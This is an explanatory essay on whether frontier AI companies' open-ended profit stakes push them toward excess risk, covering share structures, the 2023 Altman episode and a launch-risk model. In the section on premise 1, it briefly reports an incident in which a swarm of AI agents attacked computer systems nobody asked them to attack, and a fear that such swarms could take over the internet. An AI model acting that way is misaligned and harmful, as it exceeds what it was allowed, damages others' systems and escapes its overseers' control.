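# Building powerful AI and owning its profits: is the combination the core institutional risk of frontier AI companies?

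## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Several of their leaders say openly that the systems they build could cause a catastrophe. Their investors and staff own shares that gain from every dollar of profit, with no upper limit. According to one argument, the danger comes mainly from building such a technology while also owning its profits. On this view, whoever does both will take more risk than the rest of the world would choose to bear, even if the people involved are careful and mean well. The argument includes the historical claim that the builders of nuclear and biological weapons had no such stake.

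Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The most capable AI systems could, now or soon, cause a catastrophe.
2. The builders (the companies, and the people in them with the authority) decide how fast and how safely to proceed.
3. The builders hold an open-ended stake in the profits.
4. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no part in the decision.
5. So the stake pulls the builders' decisions towards too much risk.

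"Too much" here means more than the builders would accept if they had to count everyone's losses as their own. Premise 5 also contains two claims, one about incentives and one about conduct. The first is that a person who keeps a share of the winnings and bears little of the losses can come out ahead on gambles that are bad for people as a whole, which is close to arithmetic. The second is that builders act on this incentive, knowingly or not, which doesn't follow from the first.

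The stronger conclusion is that this is the *core* institutional risk of frontier AI companies. "Institutional" limits the claim to how people have organised the work, leaving aside the technical problem of making AI systems behave as intended. "Core" ranks the stake above the organisation's other possible faults, such as secrecy, haste, weak oversight or rivalry. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject that ranking.

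### The terms

A café owner pays the rent, the wages, the coffee supplier and the bank, and keeps whatever money remains. The right to that remainder is a **residual claim**. The bank gets only its interest, even when the café does well. Shareholders in a company hold the same kind of claim as the café owner, divided into shares.

A residual claim is **open-ended**, or unbounded, when it has no ceiling. An ordinary share is open-ended because there is no point at which further profit stops mattering to its holder, but no company can pay out an infinite sum, since the economy it sells to is finite. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, slightly blurred the difference between open-ended and infinite in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). At the time, OpenAI capped what its investors and employees could receive,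 and Sutskever compared its equity to a bond, which is gone once the company has paid it out. He contrasted this "finite obligation" with the "infinite obligation" of normal companies.

If *P* is the profit available to owners and *s* is the holder's share, an open-ended stake pays *s* × *P*, and a stake with a profit cap of *C* pays *s* × *P* or *C*, whichever is smaller. OpenAI's first investors had a cap of 100 times their money, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion. An open-ended stake has no such cap, but its value at any time is still finite. For example, 1% of a company worth $2 trillion is worth $20 billion, and gains another $10 billion if the company's value rises by half.

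**Limited liability** is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose someone invests $1,000 in a coach company, and a badly maintained coach crashes. If the victims' claims exceed what the company owns, the victims are not paid in full. The shareholder loses the $1,000 but keeps any other property, such as a house.

An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a household that heats with a wood stove saves on its bills while the neighbours breathe the smoke. Benefits matter to the argument too, because most of the good that AI might do would go to people who own none of it.

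**Economic rights** entitle their holder to a share of the profits, and **control rights** entitle their holder to decide, or to choose who decides. The same people usually hold both, but at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's they were split. Unilever, the parent company, owned the profits, while guardians of the brand's social mission had powers to override it. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism. Fortune (2026), reporting in June on a law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counted only three companies that have ever put such guardians into a for-profit structure. The case is relevant to AI because premise 2 concerns control and premise 3 concerns money, and different people may hold the two kinds of rights.

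### Where the argument comes from

No single text seems to set out all five premises and the conclusion. The closest thing to an early statement of the argument is a remark about pay.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later Altman proposed paying the researchers in Y Combinator equity instead, so that they would still have a large financial upside but one "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this ought to remove part of the conflict. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and The Verge covered the June email among the exhibits in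 the trial between the two men.

Altman's email already includes a builder, a stake, a conflict and a remedy, which is to pay people well out of someone else's profits. Altman did not say what the conflict was. He calls safety "a first-class requirement" in the same email, so he may have meant that researchers' financial interests could conflict with their caution. He may equally have meant the choice between selling the technology and giving it away. He does not rank the conflict above other dangers in the email.

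OpenAI tried the remedy. By February 2016, according to the same archive, its founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a quarter of a percent of Y Combinator stock. Musk had objected the previous November, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, that Y Combinator shares on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He preferred an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it.

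The clearest public version came from Altman, eight years after the first emails. By then OpenAI had investors, whose returns were capped. In a March 2023 interview, reproduced in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that because of its structure OpenAI did not have an incentive to capture unlimited value, and added, "I worry about the people who do." Pressed on this, he said that capitalism's incentives to create and capture unlimited value made him "a little afraid", though he expected people's better angels to win. He was describing his competitors, but his worry applies to any company without a cap, which now includes OpenAI because it has since given up its own.

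Others have made only the part of the argument that links money to judgement. When OpenAI was discussing an equity stake for Altman, Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Fortune (2024) that investors and company leaders may come to put financial returns ahead of long-term consequences for society. She noted that OpenAI's founders had created the original nonprofit to prevent this.

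### Arguments that resemble it

Many people think AI is dangerous whoever builds it. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Their fear is about the systems, so it would remain even if every AI company were transferred to a government department staffed by civil servants on fixed salaries. The argument about stakes, however, implies that such a transfer would make the work safer. Writers often mix the two objections. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects in its title to the product under any owner, then asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future, which is an objection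 to the owners.

A separate complaint is that a few people will keep the wealth AI creates. In *Capital Without Justification*, the essayist vizierprime argues that the owners of AI systems have a claim to a return on assembling them, but not to the whole surplus, because the systems also drew on publicly funded science and the writing of billions of people. Epoch AI, a research group, compares remedies such as sovereign wealth funds, through which a government owns capital and distributes the dividends. These arguments concern who deserves the wealth and how to share it. Sharing it fairly is neither necessary nor sufficient to reduce the risk created by builders' profit incentive. A state could tax AI fortunes heavily and distribute the money fairly, but a builder who still kept 1% of each additional dollar would have a reason to hurry. A company could also cap its builders' returns and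 send the excess to a foundation that benefits only the rich, which would be unjust but would still weaken the incentive.

Concentrated power is a separate concern. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", citing among other things the large data centres they control, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This kind of power does not depend on profit, since a charity that alone controlled the most capable system would have just as much of it. The remedies also differ. Breaking one large company into six smaller ones would spread the power, but the shareholders of all six would still have open-ended stakes, and the companies would be in closer competition.

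### Which premises need testing

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei judged that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. A company that voices such fears cannot easily defend itself by calling them overblown, though many people think they are.

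Premise 2 is partly common ground. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI, including how carefully they train a model, what safeguards they put in place, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that the risks also depend on the societies that govern AI. It is open to question how much those societies constrain the builders, and who inside a company makes the choices. A Financial Times columnist, in *AI companies are just companies*, grants that Amodei is sincere about safety but thinks this makes no difference, because investors will fire any chief executive who strikes a balance they dislike. This can be true only if the investors have the votes or some other power over the company.

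The other hold on these companies may be money. Many people in the field still call them "labs". A forum user, sawyer (2025), in *Stop calling them labs*, wants the word dropped because it makes large businesses sound like harmless research groups. Sloan (2026), in *You don't have to tell them “labs”*, says it implies "a kind of innocence" that the companies have lost in their rush to commercialise. A more substantial argument is that AI developers should be treated as profit-maximising corporations, whatever their charters say. On this argument, staying at the frontier takes computing power that only giant technology firms and large investors can finance, and those backers want a return. If a developer gives up profit for safety, they can move their money and chips to a rival, and the best researchers will follow the chips. So the developers that remain at the frontier are the ones that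 behave as profit-maximisers, including any that began with other aims. If so, outsiders should expect little from legal structures meant to protect a company's mission or from voluntary safety policies, and should read the companies' proposals for regulation as lobbying.

The strength of this argument is that it reaches premise 5 by selection, without assuming that anyone is greedy, but it proves less than it seems to. OpenAI raised billions under a profit cap, so backers will sometimes fund a company that limits its profits. Big firms in other industries keep expensive voluntary promises for years, sometimes because the promise helps them recruit and sometimes because they are too entrenched for the cost to hurt. Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* takes a middle position, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at most "mission-constrained" profit-maximisers. Both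 are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns. How tightly the mission constrains them is an empirical question. If backers do the selecting, their open-ended stake is the one that matters, and taking shares away from the staff would change little.

Premise 3 is also a matter of fact, and the answer varies between companies and between people in the same company.

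Premise 4 is weaker for the very worst outcomes, because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the shareholders too, and limited liability would not help them. It still has some force there, since a founder who weighs only his own death ignores the deaths of some eight billion other people. In lesser disasters, such as a crippling cyberattack, the owners could well lose only their investment. If AI cures diseases, most of the gain will go to patients rather than shareholders, and a builder who ignores that gain has too little reason to hurry. Ignoring the harm has the opposite effect, and premise 4 does not establish which effect is larger.

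Most of the disagreement is over premise 5. Amodei accepts part of it, writing in his September essay that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make the risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei replies in his November essay that commercial success can also reduce the risks. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits join because of it and tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt it too. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Companies also have a simpler commercial reason to be careful, since customers want reliable products and an accident can ruin a company.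 Alexander observes that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, so their concern at least did not begin as a sales pitch.

None of that shows the concern will last once the shares are worth a fortune. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit version of OpenAI. In a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions. They had not pressed the question of who would control the company, because their equity seemed good enough. This is only one episode, and it concerned governance rather than the safety of a model, but the builders themselves admitted that a financial stake had distorted their judgement on something they thought important. Anthropic appears to take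 the possibility seriously. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported in August that the company was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

The ranking in the stronger conclusion is harder to establish than any of the premises because it requires a comparison with whatever else drives the companies, most obviously rivalry. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race, between countries as well as companies, may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Quartz drew a similar thesis from Amodei's January essay, that the prize is so attractive and its strategic value so obvious that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Strategic value is separate from profit, so a government laboratory with no shareholders could want it just as badly. If it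 did, a builder without a financial stake might take much the same risks.

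## Who holds the profits and who holds control at the leading AI companies?

As of late 2026, premise 3, that the builders hold an open-ended stake in the profits, is true of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. None of the four caps what a shareholder can receive. The companies differ in who chooses the directors, but ordinary outside shareholders do not have that power at any of them.

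### Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Cameron puts the company's value at $1.27 trillion at the close and over $2 trillion at its peak earlier in the day. On the share count behind the lower figure, a value of $2 trillion would require a price above $150, but trading opened at $111.50. The two figures therefore probably count different shares, perhaps because one leaves out staff options.

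Before such a sale a company must publish a prospectus. In Anthropic's, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. The ordinary shares on offer carry a right to profits with no upper limit, so the company itself supplies premise 1 and premise 3 in a single document. That document, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, divides money and votes among five classes of share:

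| Class | Who holds it | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff | Yes, without a ceiling | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
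| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to control without profit. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The four current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They can only choose directors and give advice. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. A trustee who disliked a planned release could not stop it, and could only help replace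 the directors who had allowed it.

Trustees with no financial stake in the company can still elect directors who have one. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the four directors the trust had elected as of April 2026 included Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. She and the other six founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the close of the first day of trading.

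The founders also control the general vote, which covers almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. New share issues cannot dilute their Class F share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. It lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. The share has no economic rights, but the founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that a Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up holds roughly 5% of the company, in the form of 846.8 million Class N shares. On that basis, each founder holds about 1.4% and gains about $1.4 billion for every $100 billion added to the company's value. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share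 would preserve their votes if they did.

Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares, at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares in other awards. Cameron values these holdings at more than $270 billion at the closing price. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the average is around $50 million each, but the distribution is very uneven. One estimate gives 600 early employees more than $100 million each and up to 2,800 people more than $10 million, so about half the staff may hold at least that much. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the day of the listing, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

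Two of Anthropic's largest outside owners are also its suppliers. According to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), Google held about 14% of the company and Amazon held a share in the mid-to-high teens in June 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Each stake was worth $135 billion or more. A contract limits Google's stake to 15% but does not cap the return on its shares. Google therefore earns money when Anthropic, a direct competitor, does well.

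Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss the trustees and their directors. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". Anthropic calls it a failsafe and has not published the size of the majority required. Three of the company's legal advisers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), defended it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a protection for stockholders. They wrote that the required majority rises over time because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful, and they described the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post, seems to contradict the idea that investors could override the trust. It interprets the earlier charter to mean that Anthropic cannot disempower the holder of the Class T stock while that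 stock exists, and that only the trust can convert it. Both accounts may be right, because the charter secures the powers of whoever holds the stock, while an amendment to the trust could change who the trustees are.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) was written in June, before Anthropic published its prospectus. But under the new share classes, public shareholders can never hold a majority of the general vote. If the founders' share counts towards an override, they would need the founders' agreement. If only shares with a claim on the profits count, the owners of those shares, including founders and staff, decide. In both cases, the people who could override the disinterested trustees have an open-ended stake.

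### OpenAI

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025 and dropped its cap on returns. According to Fried and Reiter, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, then owned 26%, Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors together with current and former employees owned 47%. Every later sale of new shares dilutes these stakes. The foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a set valuation.

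The foundation appoints every director. Holders of two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the foundation can refill the seats at once. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, insisted on these terms. As written, the terms are stricter than those at Anthropic, where directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns and no rule sets how much weight to give either.

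OpenAI, however, separates money from control less cleanly than Anthropic does. The foundation that appoints OpenAI's board owned about a quarter of the company, with no cap on its returns, while Anthropic's trust owns nothing of value. The foundation's gains go to charity rather than to its directors, but the directors decide which causes receive them. Fried and Reiter think this could make the directors slightly less willing to sacrifice profit. A director who wants to fund medical research on a large scale also has a reason to hurry, though arguably a more respectable one than a shareholder has.

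All but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The exception is the chair of the safety committee, who must not be a director of the company. OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". But the overlap also leaves few people who can check one board's decisions without having helped make them.

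### Google and SpaceX

Google's AI work, including the research unit Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company whose value first passed $3 trillion in September 2025. DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity, but no trust or foundation has a say in choosing Alphabet's board. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a class of shares with ten votes each, so they hold just over half of the votes but much less of the equity.

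SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 IPO, a record until Anthropic's IPO broke it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, has long held a large minority of the equity and a large majority of the votes. He therefore has the final say over the company's Grok models and is also the largest single owner of its profits, and no trustee or foundation separates the two roles.

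Ordinary staff at these two companies have a weaker stake in AI profits, though it is just as open-ended. Someone who trains models at Google owns shares in a business that also sells advertising and cloud computing, and their counterpart at SpaceX owns part of a rocket maker. If AI profits doubled, their shares would rise by much less than Anthropic's. By the argument's logic, the incentive should be strongest at the two companies that do nothing but AI, which have also built the most elaborate defences against it.

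Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders at Anthropic, Alphabet or SpaceX, and at OpenAI they cannot appoint any directors. The Financial Times columnist who expected investors to fire any chief executive who struck a balance they disliked was therefore wrong about their voting power. Any discipline from investors would have to come by means other than voting.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

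OpenAI in November 2023 is the closest a frontier AI company has come to being fully controlled by people with no share of its profits. A nonprofit board controlled the company's for-profit arm. The directors had no duty to make money for investors and apparently owned little or no equity. OpenAI had told its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November the board removed Altman as chief executive and director, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision moments beforehand. It privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one of them replied that destroying it "could be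 consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board named a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team.

By the next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal three days earlier, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen as Altman's replacement. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned. Adam D'Angelo was the only director behind the dismissal to keep a seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

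The employees had money at risk as well as jobs. Thrive was due to buy some of their shares, and OpenAI had given them few other chances to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes outside investors pulling out of employee share sales after the dismissal and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. The chapter adds that the sale to Thrive closed in February 2024, after Altman's return. The sale valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so an employee's shares had nearly tripled in value. OpenAI still capped returns then, but the cap was too high to affect gains of that size.

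Money could explain why the employees signed the letter, but so could other motives. The board had given them hardly any explanation, their employer seemed about to collapse, and nearly everyone around them was signing. Loyal staff on fixed salaries might well have signed too. Leaving for Microsoft could also have cost the signatories much of the value of their OpenAI shares, so the letter made better financial sense as a threat than as a plan. The Harvard chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. Fried and Reiter think that concern about haste played a part in the dismissal, but allow that the directors may simply not have liked Altman. The episode is strong evidence that legal control can fail when staff are ready to walk out together, but much weaker evidence of how far their shares made them ready to do so.

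### Employees and suppliers as owners

The Harvard chapter generalizes from the case, starting with Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's work on "amoral drift", their name for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by dirtier methods. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so feels no responsibility for it and sells. The directors expect this and adopt the dirty methods themselves to keep their jobs. The natural remedy is to take power from shareholders and give it to a protected board, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

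According to the chapter, the companies protected their boards from the wrong people. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and vast computing power but does not earn enough to pay for them in cash, so it pays partly in equity. Employees on a plain salary and suppliers waiting for payment prefer a stable company, because they may lose their jobs or payments if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Once they own shares, they gain from a successful gamble as any shareholder would. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by withdrawing what they provide. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

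The chapter also finds a gap in the legal oversight of Anthropic's trustees. According to the company's advisers, Anthropic and sufficiently large groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. Stockholders have a reason to sue a trustee who costs them money, but little reason to sue one who approves a strategy that is profitable and dangerous.

Anthropic in late 2026 illustrates the theory better than OpenAI did in 2023. Its staff hold more than $270 billion in shares and options. Amazon and Google have no votes, but their financial ties to Anthropic are large enough that it will listen to them. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. In April, Google promised up to $40 billion of further investment, and Nolan reports that $30 billion of it depends on milestones.

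Going public could weaken the effect or strengthen it. In 2023, OpenAI's employees depended on a buyer whom the crisis might have scared off. Anthropic's employees can increasingly sell on the stock exchange, and those who have sold have less reason to defend the share price. But the share price also reacts to every announcement within minutes, so if Anthropic's board held back a major model on safety grounds, employees could see that afternoon how much money the decision had cost them.

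The theory is less convincing when it treats the staff as having a single motive. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI, both eventually left despite their shares. But they later started companies that could compete with OpenAI, and Gioino notes that neither gave the new company a board or trust able to override investors.

The chapter proposes modest remedies. A company could pay staff in shares whose number falls if its systems cause accidents. But somebody would have to measure safety, and that person would have great power over everyone's pay. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while the harm might appear much later. A company could instead borrow from investors who accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and pay its staff in cash. The chapter expresses doubt that enough of these investors exist.

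### Guardians who do too much

The usual criticism of boards like OpenAI's, which the superstakeholder argument supports, is that they will give in to profit. Fried and Reiter warn of the opposite failure, by "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. Investors can't replace these guardians, and a company can't pay them by results because nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward it. They may therefore harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

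In the first case, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced in July 2021, against the wishes of its parent company, Unilever, that they would not renew the licence of the firm that made and sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. In the second case, OpenAI's board risked the whole company to remove Altman, but he ended up back in charge and most of the directors were gone.

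Two failures among three companies is a small sample, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement had run for about twenty years without a public quarrel. The claim that OpenAI's board made the company less safe also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, since the researchers who later left might have done so even if the directors had kept quiet. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

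Even so, the paper gives a reason to doubt that separating profit from control would be enough. Taking away a controller's financial stake removes a bad reason to take risks, but it doesn't give the controller a good reason to judge those risks well. Fried and Reiter are not reassured by the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which charitable bodies have long controlled. Hershey's trust uses the company's dividends to run a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation uses its dividends largely to support research and other good causes. The two charities rarely clash with investors because they too want a profitable company. Their lack of conflict is therefore little evidence of how a board would perform when its task is sometimes to turn profit down.

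On this view, Anthropic's kill switch is a sensible compromise. Fried told Gioino that trustees who fear dismissal will push the company in their direction but "can't go too far". The paper acknowledges that such trustees can do less to protect the public. Fried also said the arrangement was still untested and might need ten or fifteen years of success before anyone copied it.

Fried and Reiter reach a conclusion about OpenAI that is close to the superstakeholder argument. They do not expect its present directors to defy investors soon, as the board did in 2023, partly because if the board stopped a project, engineers could take it to another company or start their own. The directors are legally as free to defy investors as their predecessors were, but they have seen most of those predecessors lose their seats.

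### Do the companies behave alike?

A company's legal form should make little difference to its conduct if boards of every design must give way to the people who supply the money, machines and talent. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, reaches roughly this conclusion in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The report covers three companies with different legal forms: Alphabet, an ordinary corporation; Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust; and OpenAI, which has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and now a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's changes also allow a comparison over time. Lévesque compares each company's stated mission with its practices and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", settling conflicts in favour of financial interest.

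Lévesque, like others, attributes this to the companies' constant need for outside capital. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A company in that position cannot ignore its investors for long, even if they have no votes.

A change in Anthropic's safety policy is some evidence for Lévesque's side. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026 that Anthropic, which had previously paused work on models it could class as dangerous, would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. By then the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, though it did not fill the last of those seats until April. But the change is as consistent with competitive pressure as with greed. A pause protects the public less once another company has released an equally dangerous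 model, and a director on a fixed salary might have voted for the same change.

OpenAI's restructuring fits the conclusion less well. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have removed the profit cap and reduced the nonprofit to a shareholder without control. SoftBank, a large investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve any change to the nonprofit, and in May 2025, after discussions with them, OpenAI agreed to leave it in control. Investors still got uncapped returns. The nonprofit kept control because of OpenAI's legal history as a charity, whereas an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet would have had no charity for the attorneys general to protect.

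That outcome concerned who holds power, and Lévesque could fairly answer that power matters only if someone uses it. The board that used its power in 2023 lost within five days. Still, the word "ultimately" makes the conclusion hard to disprove, because anyone who accepts it can treat each sacrifice that Amodei credits to Anthropic as a delay before market pressure prevails. The conclusion would be easier to test if it specified in advance how large a sacrifice, and how long sustained, would count against it.

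The similarity between the companies also has several possible causes. All three have shareholders with uncapped returns, but they also buy the same kinds of chips, compete for the same researchers and watch one another's releases. Comparing them with a frontier company whose directors and staff owned none of the profits would help show how much of their conduct comes from the stake, but none of the leading companies fits that description.

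## How does an open-ended stake change the risk a builder will accept?

We can calculate how a stake affects a single decision even without a stake-free frontier company for comparison. We start with a company that has no rivals.

### One launch decision

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a new model ready. If it launches now instead of spending another year on safety tests, its owners immediately gain $500 billion, which they keep whatever happens next. Launching early also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and cost society $100 trillion in all. These figures are invented, but the reasoning works with others.

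A founder who owns 1% of the company gains $5 billion from the launch. The founder's shares are worth $10 billion, so an extra 1% chance of losing them costs $100 million on average. The gain is fifty times the expected loss, so a founder who looks only at the money will launch. Society's expected loss is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, which is twice the owners' total gain of $500 billion. The world is worse off on average unless customers and everyone else gain at least another $500 billion from the earlier launch.

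How much added risk would the founder accept? Let *s* be the founder's share, *V* the company's value and *G* the owners' gain from launching. If the catastrophe would also kill the founder, let *X* be what the founder's own survival is worth to them. Launching brings the founder *sG* and, with probability *q*, costs them *sV* + *X*. They break even when *sG* = *q*(*sV* + *X*), so the highest added risk they will accept is

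*q* = *sG* / (*sV* + *X*)

If the founder would survive the catastrophe, *X* is zero and *q* is 50%. The founder would launch at anything up to even odds of destroying the company. If the catastrophe would kill the founder, who values survival at $490 billion, *q* is 5 / (10 + 490), or 1%. (If the catastrophe wiped out the $500 billion gain as well, the 50% would fall to 33% and the 1% would barely change.)

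When *X* is zero, the founder's share cancels out of the formula. An engineer with $1 million of shares would accept the same 50% risk as the founder with $10 billion. A larger stake doesn't in itself make its holder more reckless, because the holder also has more to lose. Its size matters only when part of the loss doesn't grow with the stake, such as the founder's life if its value is fixed at $490 billion. In that case, if launching always adds half the company's value, the founder would accept a risk of 8.5% when the company is worth $10 trillion and about 34% when it is worth $100 trillion. The accepted risk can never exceed 50%, which is *G*/*V*, because the founder always has the shares to lose.

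For society, the highest acceptable risk is the total benefit of launching divided by the total loss in a catastrophe. If the owners' $500 billion were the only benefit, that would be 0.5%. If the launch also brought medical treatments forward and was worth $5 trillion to everyone, it would be 5%, and society should want a launch that adds one percentage point of risk. The 50% risk the owners would accept is far too high in both cases. It would be too low only if the total benefit exceeded $50 trillion, a hundred times the owners' gain, because the total loss is a hundred times the owners' loss. A stake therefore makes builders too bold if their share of the benefits is larger than their share of the harm, and too cautious if it is smaller. They are more likely to be too bold when the catastrophe is larger relative to the company.

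### Capped and salaried builders

Now suppose the company caps what each employee can receive at $100 million. An employee whose shares have already reached the cap gains nothing from the launch and could lose $100 million, so they would refuse any added risk. A colleague with $10 million of shares could gain $5 million or lose $10 million, and would accept an added risk of 50%, just as they would without a cap. Someone with $80 million could gain only $20 million before reaching the cap, and would accept 25%. A cap therefore restrains people only when they are close to it. Under OpenAI's old limit of 100 times the original investment, an investor who had tripled their money still had a strong financial reason to want more.

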